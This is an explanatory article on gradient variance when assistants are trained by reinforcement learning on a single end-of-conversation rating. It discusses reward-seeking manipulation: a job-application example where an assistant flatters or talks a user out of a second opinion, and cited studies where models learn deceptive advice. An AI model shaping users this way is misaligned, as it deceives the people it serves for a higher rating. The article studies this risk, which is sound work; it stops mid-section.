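# Policy-gradient variance in conversations rewarded only at the end

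## Training an assistant on one reward per conversation

Reinforcement learning scores the outcome of a system's actions with a number, called the reward, and adjusts the system's parameters to make actions that preceded high rewards more likely. Developers of language-model assistants use it to fit an assistant to what people like. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare single replies and the assistant learns to produce the kind they prefer. Most conversations run longer than one reply, though, and *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a move towards optimising whole conversations.

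The simplest way to give an assistant one reward per conversation is to collect a single number when the conversation ends, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up, or whether the user came back the next day. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that feedback on the whole conversation works better than marks for each message. Suppose an assistant asks for more details before it answers. A rater who sees only that message can hardly judge whether a direct answer would have been better, because that depends on what the user replies and how the assistant uses the reply.

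The drawback is that one number covers the whole conversation. If a ten-turn conversation earns four stars, the rating doesn't show which messages earned them. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem, and it makes every estimate of how to improve the assistant noisy. Averaging out the noise takes more conversations, which costs money. The noise may also limit which habits an assistant can learn, including subtle ways of changing its users so that they rate it higher.

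### The user as environment and as judge

A conversation has $T$ turns, each made up of one assistant message and the user's reply. At turn $t$, the assistant sees the transcript so far, $h_t$, and samples a message $a_t$ from the policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, a probability distribution over messages, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The only reward is the terminal reward $R$, which the user gives after the last turn.

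A user comes to a conversation with beliefs, a mood and expectations that affect both their replies and their rating, but the transcript never shows these in full. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models them as a cognitive state, which includes anything that bears on how the person evaluates events and which the AI system's actions can change. Each message from the assistant adds text to the transcript and may also change the user's cognitive state, and the final rating depends on both.

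So the assistant acts on the same user who supplies $R$. A chess program, by contrast, can't make a move that changes the rule for deciding who won. Here, user-shaping means changing the user's beliefs, mood or habits during a conversation so that the later reward is higher. Much of it is harmless or beneficial. A tutor who leaves a pupil more confident at algebra may well earn a higher rating for it, and Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main value of an educational assistant. The worry is influence that the user would have refused if asked beforehand.

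### Score, policy gradient and REINFORCE

Training aims to raise the expected reward $\mathbb{E}[R]$. The policy gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest. Computing this direction exactly would require averaging over every possible conversation with every possible user, so training estimates it from a sample of conversations.

The building block is the score of a message,

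$$s_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

the direction that makes the chosen message more likely. Its mean under the current policy is zero. The probabilities of all possible messages sum to one, so $\sum_a \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta = 0$. Kandasamy, Bachrach and colleagues (2017), in *Batch Policy Gradient Methods for Improving Neural Conversation Models*, relied on the same identity in an early attempt to train customer-service chatbots on human marks, which they described as noisy and expensive.

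REINFORCE, an estimator that dates from 1992, multiplies the reward by the sum of the scores:

$$\hat g = R \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t.$$

After a well-rated conversation, this makes every message in it more likely, the useless ones along with the useful ones. Over many conversations the useless pushes cancel and the useful ones remain. Two lines show why. Write $\tau$ for everything that happens in a conversation, including the user's changes of mind and the rating, and $p_\theta(\tau)$ for its probability:

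$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$$

$$= \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\Big].$$

The second line holds because $\log p_\theta(\tau)$ is the sum of the assistant's terms, whose gradients are the scores, and the user's terms, which do not contain $\theta$ and so have zero gradient.

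That last step is important for user-shaping because it means the estimator needs no model of the user. Nobody has to specify how a remark in turn 2 affects the user's mood in turn 9, and the assistant need not represent that effect as a plan. If the remark raises the average rating, the expectation already includes the effect. The result still holds when the user's state of mind is unobserved. *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026), a study of agents that work over many turns, takes the standard approach to partially observed settings and treats the full history as the state on which the policy acts.

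A message consists of tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. The probability of the message is the product of the tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and a turn's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, used this identity to correct his earlier claim that treating a text as many separate actions makes the gradient noisier than treating it as one. With a single terminal reward, every token's score is multiplied by the same $R$, so the estimator is the same whether each token or each turn counts as an action.

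### PPO and GRPO

Developers rarely use REINFORCE unmodified. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which usually replaces $R$ with an estimated advantage. The advantage is how much better a message is than the policy's average message at that point: $A(h_t, a_t) = Q(h_t, a_t) - V(h_t)$, where $V$ is the expected final reward given the transcript and $Q$ is the expected final reward once the assistant has also sent $a_t$. A learned function, the critic, predicts $V$. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy. It tracks the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and once an update has pushed that ratio outside a band around 1, the objective gives no further credit for pushing it the same way. This guards against updates that are too large but adds no information about which direction to move the policy. On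 seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the version without any limit averaged −0.39, and the version with a band from 0.8 to 1.2 averaged 0.82.

A critic for a language model takes a lot of memory and compute because it is typically about as large as the policy, according to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a model for mathematical problems. The report adds that a reward on the last token alone makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. It introduced GRPO, which uses no critic. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, 64 in that work. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the answer gets the same advantage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, notes that GRPO is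 often run with far more samples per prompt than alternative algorithms, because an answer's advantage is measured entirely relative to the other answers in its group. For conversations, the group would consist of several complete conversations from the same opening. A simulated user can restart from that opening as often as the developer likes, but a live user can't, because they have already had the first conversation.

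### Two ways to a high rating

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her with a job application, and the conversation runs to ten turns. In its tenth message, the assistant could use ordinary flattery, returning the finished letter and saying that few applicants write this well. She is pleased and presses thumbs-up, so the reward comes immediately after the flattery.

The other way begins in turn 2, when she mentions that her brother, who hires people for a living, has offered to read the draft. The assistant replies that relatives are poor judges of such letters and that too many opinions flatten a writer's voice. Seven turns of normal editing follow, and the tenth message contains no praise. Her brother would have noticed that the letter omits the one qualification the advertisement asked for, but she hasn't shown it to him, so she rates the help higher than she otherwise would have.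 The assistant received no reward when it made the remark in turn 2, which may even have annoyed her slightly.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) built a two-turn version of this second route. A simulated user who is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, asks the assistant for advice. What the user then does affects how they rate the rest of the conversation. The researchers made the harmful choice turn out pleasant, which they concede is unrealistic, so an early message that plays down the risks leads to higher ratings later.

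A terminal reward favours such messages. Carroll and colleagues use "final reward" for an objective that judges everything by the user's state of mind at the end, and they expect it to give an AI system almost unlimited freedom to influence people, because the user's earlier evaluations don't count. At turn 1 the woman might well object to an assistant that talks her out of a second opinion, but she doesn't give a rating until turn 10. In their analysis, a longer conversation leaves room for influence that takes several steps, and time for its gains to make up for any earlier losses. It can also leave time for the damage to affect the rating, as it would if she were still talking to the assistant when the rejection arrived.

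However, an incentive does not settle what an assistant learns, because training follows an estimate of the gradient, which can differ from the true one. One hopeful argument is that this gap could protect users. The remark about relatives shifts the average rating by a small amount $\delta$, but the rating also depends on nine other messages, the user's day and luck, and the noise grows with the length of the conversation. If $\delta$ is too small to detect in that noise, training would never find a policy that shapes its users, even though such a policy would get higher ratings. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for their users' well-being, makes the similar point that feedback becomes sparse and noisy as horizons grow, and optimisation drifts towards whatever signal is dense. Its conclusion is less hopeful, since the same noise also keeps an assistant from learning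 what does people lasting good.

Williams and colleagues offer a little hopeful evidence. Their models did not become much more harmful when trained over horizons of up to ten steps than when trained over one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, a weakness of their optimiser, and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve.

The argument also depends on more than the distance between the message and the reward, because REINFORCE multiplies the scores of turn 2 and turn 10 by the same $R$. If the remark about relatives raised the rating as much as the flattery did, and came up as often, it would stand out from the noise just as well. The argument therefore holds only if the signal for user-shaping is weaker for some other reason. The eight later turns may remove most of the remark's effect on the rating. The opportunity may be rare, since few users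 mention a brother, whereas an assistant can practise flattery in a conversation of any length. Or the training method may favour messages close to the reward, which REINFORCE does not.

### Measuring the noise

REINFORCE is unbiased, so enough conversations will always reveal $\delta$, even when the signal is faint. The argument depends on how many conversations that takes.

The variance of the estimator measures how far $\hat g$ scatters around its mean from one conversation to the next, summed over all parameters. Averaging over a batch of $B$ independent conversations divides it by $B$. Pernot and Retault define the signal-to-noise ratio as the length of the mean gradient divided by the square root of that summed variance. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, work with a closely related quantity, the noise scale:

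$$\mathcal{B} = \frac{\text{variance of } \hat g \text{ for one conversation}}{\lVert \nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[R] \rVert^2}.$$

The simple noise scale equals one over the squared signal-to-noise ratio of a single conversation, and is the batch size at which noise and signal balance. At that size, the best available step makes half the progress of a noiseless one. Doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step when the batch is far smaller than the noise scale, but adds little when it is far larger. This formula assumes that the objective curves equally in all directions. McCandlish and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic, but found that the simple noise scale usually differs from the full one only by a small constant factor. They also predicted larger noise scales in complex reinforcement learning, partly because of credit assignment.

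Developers can measure the noise scale without knowing the true gradient. The squared length of an estimated gradient is, on average, the squared length of the true gradient plus the variance divided by $B$, so measurements at two batch sizes give two equations for the two unknowns. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) applied this method to ordinary language-model training, using batch sizes of 1 and 64 and averaging over 4,096 batches.

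The noise scale of the whole gradient can be a poor guide to whether training will strengthen one faint habit. A gradient that points mainly towards clearer answers and more flattery may have a modest noise scale, even though its small user-shaping component is far below the noise in every batch. To assess that component, signal and noise should be compared along its own direction. Even a habit too faint to detect in any single update can build up over a long run, because many small noisy steps average out much as one large batch does.

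In the simplest case, the conversation has one turn and the assistant chooses between two messages, each with probability one half, with a single parameter for the log-odds between them. The score is $+\tfrac12$ for the first message and $-\tfrac12$ for the second. The user presses thumbs-up ($R = 1$, otherwise 0) with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\delta}{2}$ after the first and $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{\delta}{2}$ after the second. The mean of $R$ times the score is $\delta/4$ and its variance is $\tfrac18 - \tfrac{\delta^2}{16}$, so the noise scale is $2/\delta^2 - 1$. If the two thumbs-up rates differ by ten percentage points ($\delta = 0.1$), the noise scale is 199 conversations, and if they differ by one percentage point, it is 19,999.

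Training this way takes many conversations because the reward signal is noisy for two reasons. Some of the noise comes from the estimator, which raises the probability of whichever message preceded a thumbs-up, even though half of all conversations end in one. A better estimator can remove that part. The rest comes from the user, who may or may not press the button after the very same message. Because of this randomness, telling apart two messages whose chances of a thumbs-up differ by $\delta$ takes on the order of $1/\delta^2$ conversations, whatever the estimator.

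## Why the gradient gets noisier as conversations get longer

The estimate of $1/\delta^2$ conversations is for a single turn, and REINFORCE needs more when conversations have more turns. If the user happens to be in a good mood and the reward is higher as a result, REINFORCE makes all ten messages in a ten-turn conversation more likely, instead of just one, even though the messages didn't cause the increase.

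### The linear bound

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the variance of the REINFORCE estimate from one conversation of $T$ turns is at most $CT$. This holds if the rating $R$ lies between 0 and 1, as a thumbs-up does, and the squared length of the score averages at most $C$ at every turn.

The proof is short. The variance of an estimate can't exceed its average squared length, and $R^2$ is never more than 1, so

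$$\text{Var}(\hat g) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[R^2\,\Big\lVert \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\Big\rVert^2\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big\lVert \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\Big\rVert^2.$$

Multiplying out the square gives $T$ terms of the form $\mathbb{E}\lVert s_t\rVert^2$, plus cross terms $\mathbb{E}[s_j \cdot s_t]$ for every pair of turns. The cross terms are all zero. Take $j$ to be the earlier turn. By the time the assistant chooses message $t$, message $j$ is already in the transcript and its score can't change, while the score of message $t$ averages zero whatever the transcript contains. That leaves

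$$\text{Var}(\hat g) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\lVert s_t\rVert^2 \;\le\; CT.$$

So the scores are uncorrelated across turns even when the messages are correlated. An assistant that flattered the user in turn 3 may be more likely to flatter her in turn 4, but its probabilities at turn 4 already include that tendency, and the score averages to zero under those probabilities.

*The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026), a paper on reducing variance in long tasks, compares the sum of the scores to a random walk. Someone who takes $T$ steps in random directions ends up about $\sqrt{T}$ steps from the start. Likewise, the typical size of the noise grows with $\sqrt{T}$ and its variance with $T$.

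This linear growth is slower than the quadratic growth that Jang describes as the worst case. He splits the variance of $R\sum_t s_t$ into $T$ variances and $T(T-1)/2$ covariances, and if all the covariances were positive and of similar size, the total would grow with $T^2$. These covariances include the reward, so they can be nonzero, unlike the cross terms above. But the linear bound applies to the total variance, including the covariances, so the quadratic case can't occur if the rating is bounded and the scores don't get larger in longer conversations.

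Dividing by the squared length of the mean gradient turns this into a bound on the noise scale:

$$\mathcal{B} \;\le\; \frac{CT}{\lVert \nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[R]\rVert^2} - 1.$$

The noise scale therefore grows at most linearly with conversation length if the mean gradient stays the same size, but can grow faster if it shrinks as conversations get longer.

### Rewards that accumulate, and rewards without limits

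The bound becomes $CT^3$ when the reward adds up over the conversation. Suppose the user rates each turn between 0 and 1, and $R$ is the total. Then $R$ can reach $T$, and $R^2$ can reach $T^2$. Two factors of $T$ therefore come from squaring the reward, and the third comes from summing the scores.

Part of the cubic growth comes only from using the total mark rather than the average. Using the average would divide the variance by $T^2$ and restore the linear bound, but it would also divide the squared mean gradient by $T^2$, so the noise scale would not change. The rest is real noise, and some of it is easy to remove. A mark that the user gave in turn 2 can't depend on what the assistant wrote in turn 7, yet plain REINFORCE multiplies the score of turn 7 by a total that includes that mark. As Jang notes, an estimator that multiplies each score only by later rewards avoids this. It doesn't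 help with a terminal reward, because the only reward comes after all the messages and there are no earlier rewards to drop.

Some papers report much faster growth. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), on training agents for long tasks, splits the variance at a given point into the average squared length of the score and the variance of the return that follows. It claims that the variance of the return can grow exponentially with the number of steps in the task. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, computed the variance exactly for simulated control systems in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action. Their noise-to-signal ratio is another name for the noise scale. The variance levelled off when disturbances died away from step to step, grew roughly polynomially in the borderline case, and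 grew exponentially when each step amplified the disturbance.

The reward in those systems is a penalty with no lower limit, so compounding errors can make it arbitrarily bad. A user's star rating has a minimum. The variance of a rating between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, however chaotic the conversation, so this kind of exponential growth can't occur.

### What a turn adds when it cannot affect the rating

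To see that the noise itself grows, and not just its upper bound, consider a turn whose message affects neither the rest of the conversation nor the rating, such as one where the only choice is between opening with "Sure" and "Of course". This turn contributes $R s_t$ to the estimate. Given the transcript so far, $R$ and $s_t$ are independent and $s_t$ has mean zero, so their product also has mean zero.

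The square of the turn's contribution averages $\mathbb{E}[R^2 \lVert s_t\rVert^2]$, where $s_t$ is the turn's score. The cross terms with other turns vanish, so the turn adds this full amount to the variance. If half of all conversations end in a thumbs-up regardless of what the assistant says, the turn adds half the average squared length of its score.

It helps a little to subtract a baseline, a reference value (here 1/2), from the reward before multiplying by the scores. This doesn't change the mean gradient, because the scores average zero. Since $R - \tfrac12$ is always $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$, its square is $\tfrac14$, so the irrelevant turn adds a quarter of its average squared score instead of half. No fixed baseline can reduce this to zero as long as the rating varies.

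### The two-choice example

The earlier example of a choice between two messages extends to $T$ turns. The assistant now chooses between A and B at even odds in every turn, and the same log-odds parameter sets every choice, so each score is again $+\tfrac12$ for A or $-\tfrac12$ for B. Only the first choice affects the rating, and the chance of a thumbs-up is still $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\delta}{2}$ after A and $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{\delta}{2}$ after B. For example, A might steer the user away from outside advice while B is neutral, and only the first turn might come early enough to stop her from asking anyone.

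With a baseline of $\tfrac12$, the estimate from one conversation is

$$\hat g = \big(R - \tfrac12\big)\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t.$$

Turns 2 to $T$ contribute nothing to the mean of the gradient estimate. If the first choice was A, $R - \tfrac12$ averages $\tfrac{\delta}{2}$ and the first turn's score is $\tfrac12$. If it was B, both change sign. Their product averages $\delta/4$ either way, so the mean gradient is $\delta/4$ however long the conversation is.

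For the variance, $(R-\tfrac12)^2$ is always $\tfrac14$, and the square of the summed scores averages $T/4$, because there are $T$ uncorrelated scores and the square of each is $\tfrac14$. The mean square of the estimate is therefore $T/16$. Subtracting the squared mean leaves a variance of $T/16 - \delta^2/16$, which is about $T/16$ for small $\delta$. The noise scale is

$$\mathcal{B} = \frac{T/16 - \delta^2/16}{\delta^2/16} = \frac{T}{\delta^2} - 1.$$

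Suppose $\delta = 0.02$, so that 51% of conversations end in a thumbs-up after A and 49% after B. The noise scale is then about 2,500 conversations at $T = 1$, 25,000 at $T = 10$ and 125,000 at $T = 50$. A batch of that size gives an estimate with the right sign about 84% of the time, and a batch four times larger raises this to about 98%. The number of turns in a batch at the noise scale grows faster than the number of conversations because each conversation is also longer, going from about 2,500 turns at $T = 1$ to 250,000 at $T = 10$ and 6.25 million at $T = 50$.

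The sum of the scores is half the number of As minus half the number of Bs, so REINFORCE in effect measures whether conversations with more As get better ratings. In a fifty-turn conversation, the first choice accounts for only a fiftieth of the variance in that count.

A better estimator could remove the factor of $T$. An analyst who knew that only the first turn mattered could ignore the later turns and compare the ratings of conversations that opened with A to those that opened with B. This would take about 2,500 conversations, regardless of their length. The analyst could not reduce that number, because it comes from the user's unpredictability.

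The example assumes that the signal stays the same as $T$ grows, but the signal can also grow. If each A raised the chance of a thumbs-up by $\delta = 0.02$, whatever the turn, the mean gradient would be $T\delta/4$ and the noise scale would be $1/(T\delta^2) - 1$. That is about 250 conversations at $T = 10$ and 50 at $T = 50$. So extra turns make it easier to learn a habit that helps every time it is used.

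The signal can also fade, and no estimator can recover an effect that no longer influences the user's rating. If each later turn removes a tenth of what remains of the first message's effect, an effect that starts at 0.02 shrinks to 0.0077 by the end of a ten-turn conversation, and the noise scale rises from 25,000 to about 167,000. Even the analyst who ignores the other turns would then need almost 17,000 conversations.

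### When turns do not share parameters

The noise in the two-choice example grows with $T$ because all the turns share one parameter. If each turn had its own parameter, the estimate would be a list of $T$ numbers, and the one for the first turn would be $(R - \tfrac12)s_1$. Its mean is $\delta/4$ and its variance is about $1/16$ for any $T$. After 2,500 conversations, the signal for the first choice would equal its noise, even if 49 irrelevant turns followed.

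The noise scale of the whole gradient would still be $T/\delta^2$, because it adds up the noise in all $T$ parameters. But the extra noise only changes the parameters of choices that don't affect the rating. It can slow learning indirectly if the developer limits the length of each update. When training language models, Wei and colleagues cap the length of the gradient at 1. If irrelevant noise makes the gradient longer than that, the cap shrinks the useful part and the noise by the same factor, so a higher learning rate may compensate.

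A language model lies somewhere between these two cases. It uses the same billions of parameters for every message, but the change to them that would make one kind of message more likely may have little to do with the change that would make another more likely. What matters is how much of each later score points along the direction that would strengthen the behaviour in question. Call this the overlap $\rho$. It is the mean squared component of a later turn's score along that direction, divided by the same quantity for the turn that matters. The noise scale along that direction is then about

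$$\frac{1 + \rho\,(T-1)}{\delta^2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.02$, this gives the following numbers of conversations:

| Turns | No overlap ($\rho = 0$) | Slight overlap ($\rho = 0.1$) | Full overlap ($\rho = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 2,500 | 4,750 | 25,000 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 14,750 | 125,000 |

The number of turns alone therefore doesn't determine how hard a habit is to learn. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, makes the more general point that the variance depends on how the scores vary together, on the baseline and on which conversations the policy produces, so no multiplier based on length alone holds in every case.

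In the job-application conversation, the overlap probably varies a lot between turns. Correcting a comma in turn 6 has little in common with talking the woman out of showing the letter to her brother. Choosing a confident tone over a hedged one may have much more in common with dissuading her, and the assistant makes such choices often. This suggests that user-shaping is hardest to pick out when it resembles the assistant's ordinary manner.

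But overlap can also carry signal. If a confident tone earns better ratings in general, training will strengthen that tone and may also make the remark about relatives more likely, even if training never isolates the remark's own effect on the rating. This possibility complicates the argument that noise protects users.

### Turns with only one likely message

A turn adds little noise if the assistant is almost certain which message to send. If it chooses between messages A and B and sends A with probability $p$, its score with respect to the log-odds is $1-p$ after A and $-p$ after B, and the mean square is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ but only 0.0099 when $p = 0.99$, so about 25 turns of the second kind add as much noise as one of the first. Longer conversations therefore have noisier gradients mostly because they contain more turns where the choice is uncertain. *SocialRL* (2026),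 which trains language models for social skills in dialogue, has a matching condition in its analysis of PPO, where the variance grows with the number of turns provided that the average contribution per turn doesn't fall towards zero.

*From Outcomes to Actions* warns, by contrast, that rare actions can produce very large, even unlimited, scores. Whether they do depends on how the policy is parameterized. In the two-message case, which uses log-odds, the rare message occurs only once in a hundred turns, and its score is close to 1 in size and can't exceed 1. A language model also chooses tokens through log-odds, so the same limit holds at its output, although the layers below can make the resulting gradient larger or smaller.

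The effect reverses for a robot that chooses a force from a continuous range. Han and Yang study policies that draw each action from a bell curve. When the curve is narrow, a small shift in its centre greatly changes the probability of a given action, so the scores grow as the policy becomes more predictable. If the starting states are spread much more widely than the curve, the noise-to-signal ratio grows in proportion to the variance of the starting states divided by the variance of the actions.

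Across the examples, the ratio typically rose as the policy approached the best one. In the linear problems, the best policy has no randomness, so the ratio grows without limit. In one simulated system, a single inaccurate step near the optimum made the policy collapse.

The ratio also rises in the two-choice example as the assistant settles on A, though for a different reason. If $p$ is the probability of A at every turn and about half of all conversations still end in a thumbs-up, the mean gradient is $\delta p(1-p)$ and the variance is about $Tp(1-p)/4$. The noise falls as $p$ approaches 1, but the squared signal falls faster, and the noise scale becomes

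$$\mathcal{B} \approx \frac{T}{4\,p(1-p)\,\delta^2}.$$

At $T = 10$ and $\delta = 0.02$, this is 25,000 conversations when $p = 0.5$ and about 69,000 when $p = 0.9$. The formula is symmetric in $p$ and $1 - p$, so a habit the assistant tries a tenth of the time also takes about 69,000, and one it tries once in a hundred turns takes about 630,000. Turns where the assistant is nearly certain what to do add little noise if they don't affect the reward, but a behaviour that does affect the reward is hard to learn if the assistant rarely tries it.

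### Reusing old conversations

The calculations so far assume that every conversation comes from the current policy. Generating conversations takes a lot of compute, so PPO usually makes several updates from each batch. Every update after the first uses conversations from a slightly outdated policy.

An exact correction would weight each conversation by how much likelier the new policy is to produce it than the old one was. The user's probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, which leaves a product of the assistant's ratios:

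$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

Each ratio averages 1 over the old policy's messages. If the ratios are independent and each has variance 0.1, each has mean square 1.1, so the product of $T$ ratios has mean square $1.1^T$ and variance $1.1^T - 1$. This variance is 1.6 at $T = 10$ and 116 at $T = 50$.

With weights this uneven, a few conversations dominate the average. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes this as a loss of effective sample size and notes that the weights can span several orders of magnitude in long agent transcripts. A common approximation of effective sample size divides the number of conversations by one plus the variance of the weights. By that measure, 1,000 ten-turn conversations are equivalent to about 390 fresh ones, and 1,000 fifty-turn conversations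 to fewer than nine. A small change in the policy can cause this. In a message of 200 tokens, a variance of about 0.0005 in each token's ratio gives the whole message a variance of 0.1.

This growth is exponential even for a rating between 0 and 1, but it comes entirely from using old data. When the two policies are identical, every ratio is 1 and this growth disappears.

PPO avoids the product by weighting each token by only its own ratio. This keeps the variance low but introduces a bias, which *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) traces to the transcript before the token. The ratio corrects for how likely the new policy is to choose the token, but not for how likely it is to reach that point in the conversation. PPO leaves out the second correction because it would bring back the product over all earlier choices.

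Suppose an update has just made the remark about relatives more common. An exact method would then give more weight to every later message in conversations that contain the remark. PPO doesn't, but the final rating can still influence the update to the remark's own tokens.

Clipping is a second restriction. PPO's band around 1 stops any token from having an enormous weight in the direction of the update. Wei and colleagues use a simpler variant that drops any token whose ratio is below 0.5 or above 5. They trained command-line agents on conversations that could be up to four policy versions out of date.

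Other methods balance bias and variance differently. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) analyses setting every weight to 1. This removes this source of variance, but the bias, which is zero for fresh data, grows as the policies drift apart. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes multiplying the ratios only up to and including the current token. This corrects exactly for the preceding transcript and avoids extra variance that grows exponentially with the number of tokens remaining. With a terminal reward, though, the old policy wrote the rest of the conversation, so the rating reflects its continuation rather than the current policy's.

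*Clip Your Sequences Fairly* argues for using the full product with clipping, because per-token ratios assign the same weights to the shared opening of two answers even when the new policy strongly prefers how one of them ends. In long conversations, the exponential growth makes the full product hard to use without heavy clipping, which brings back bias.

### Measured effects of length

Most of the measurements come from tasks that a program can score, so they test the effect of length without the unpredictability of a human rater.

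Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, isolated the effect of length with an artificial task. A small network labelled handwritten digits and received a reward of 1 for each correct label. They also credited each label with the rewards for later digits, over a horizon $h$ that they varied from 1 to 256. Each digit was drawn independently at random, so a label could not affect later rewards, and including them only added noise.

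For tasks like this, they derived that the covariance of the gradient is approximately

$$\Sigma + \Pi\,\big(h + \tfrac{1}{h} - 2\big).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the noise in the task itself, and $\Pi$ is the noise from misplaced credit, which vanishes at $h = 1$. Apart from the small $1/h$ term, the expression is linear in $h$ with a nonzero intercept. Since a larger batch offsets a larger variance in proportion, the amount of data needed should also be linear in $h$. The number of digits the network had to label before it reached 99% accuracy did closely follow a straight line in $h$, though less closely for short horizons and large networks. At the shortest horizons, the number even fell as $h$ grew, which they suspected was a tuning problem.

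In Hilton and colleagues' task, many rewards are credited to one action, whereas a terminal reward is credited to many actions. Both cases show roughly linear growth, but because of where the line starts, doubling the horizon doubles the data needed only once misplaced credit is the main source of noise. Hilton and colleagues considered it unclear whether realistic tasks reach that stage. User-shaping also relies on actions changing what happens later, which no action in their task does.

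Wei and colleagues tested the linear bound on two simulated control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and making a two-legged figure run, with episodes of 5, 25 and 200 actions and a single reward at the end. If the variance grows exactly as the bound does, its ratio to $C$ times the length should stay constant. For the running figure, the ratio stayed between 0.018 and 0.020, so the variance grew about 42-fold while the length grew 40-fold. For the pendulum, the ratio fell from 0.55 to 0.36, but $C$ roughly tripled, so the variance grew about 85-fold.

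In both tasks the bound held at every point they measured. For the running figure, the noise was far below the bound, mostly because the rewards were well below 1. The signal, measured as the squared length of the true gradient, also grew thirtyfold for the pendulum and doubled for the running figure. GRPO's noise scale for the running figure still rose from 144 to 4,032. Unlike in the two-choice example, actions throughout the episode affect the final reward in these tasks.

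Longer tasks are usually also harder for language models, so it is difficult to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. In *Agentic ESOpt*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the length of Sudoku puzzles by blanking out 5, 10 or 15 cells and letting a model fill at most one per turn, with a reward only at the end. They compared PPO and GRPO with evolution strategies, which change the model's parameters at random once per episode and keep the changes that score well. Evolution strategies don't sum over turns, so their variance has no built-in factor of $T$, although their noise grows with the number of parameters they change.

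The methods performed similarly at 5 and 10 blanks. At 15, evolution strategies solved 12.5 percentage points more of the puzzles than the best GRPO run. This fits the prediction, but the evaluation set for each length had only 32 puzzles, so the gap is about four puzzles. Boards with 15 blanks are also harder, which leaves fewer successes to learn from.

In *Elastic Horizon* (2026), raising the limit on agent interactions to 50 steps helped GRPO on AppWorld, a benchmark whose tasks span several apps. It hurt results on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, where training became unstable. This is roughly what we would expect from the two-choice example. More turns help when they contain actions that improve the outcome, and otherwise mainly add noise and computation.

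*The Optimal Token Baseline* links this kind of instability directly to variance. According to the paper, high variance makes the gradient suddenly grow much larger, and training then collapses, even when training subtracts the average reward of a group of answers. Noise from long conversations can therefore slow an assistant's improvement, and a few bad updates can also undo what it has already learned.

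## Baselines: subtracting the reward that was expected anyway

If a user presses thumbs-up after nine conversations in ten, another thumbs-up from her is weak evidence that the assistant's latest messages were good. REINFORCE without a baseline still makes each of those messages more likely. Subtracting a baseline $b = 0.9$, her average rating, changes the reward for a thumbs-up from $1$ to $0.1$ and the reward for a thumbs-down from $0$ to $-0.9$.

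### Why the mean gradient stays the same

With a baseline, turn $t$ contributes $(R - b)\,s_t$ to the estimate, so the baseline's own share is $-b\,s_t$. Suppose that $b$ doesn't depend on the choice of message $a_t$. It can be a constant, a function of the transcript $h_t$, or a fact about the user. Once the transcript is given, $b$ and $a_t$ are independent, and

$$\mathbb{E}[b\,s_t \mid h_t] = \mathbb{E}[b \mid h_t]\;\mathbb{E}[s_t \mid h_t] = 0,$$

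because the score averages zero under the current policy. Averaging over transcripts and adding up the turns gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}(R - b_t)\,s_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t\Big] = \nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[R].$$

Each turn can have its own baseline $b_t$, which can use facts the assistant never sees, such as the user's mood before the conversation. The assistant chooses its message from the transcript alone, so given the transcript, the user's mood doesn't affect which message it samples.

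The proof fails if the message can affect the baseline. Suppose a developer measured the user's mood after the last message, used it to predict the rating, and subtracted that prediction. Flattery in that message would raise both the mood and the rating, so the subtraction would cancel part of the gain. The developer might welcome that, but would then be training the assistant on a different objective.

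### The best constant baseline

Write $S = \sum_t s_t$ for the summed score. With a constant baseline, the variance of the estimate is

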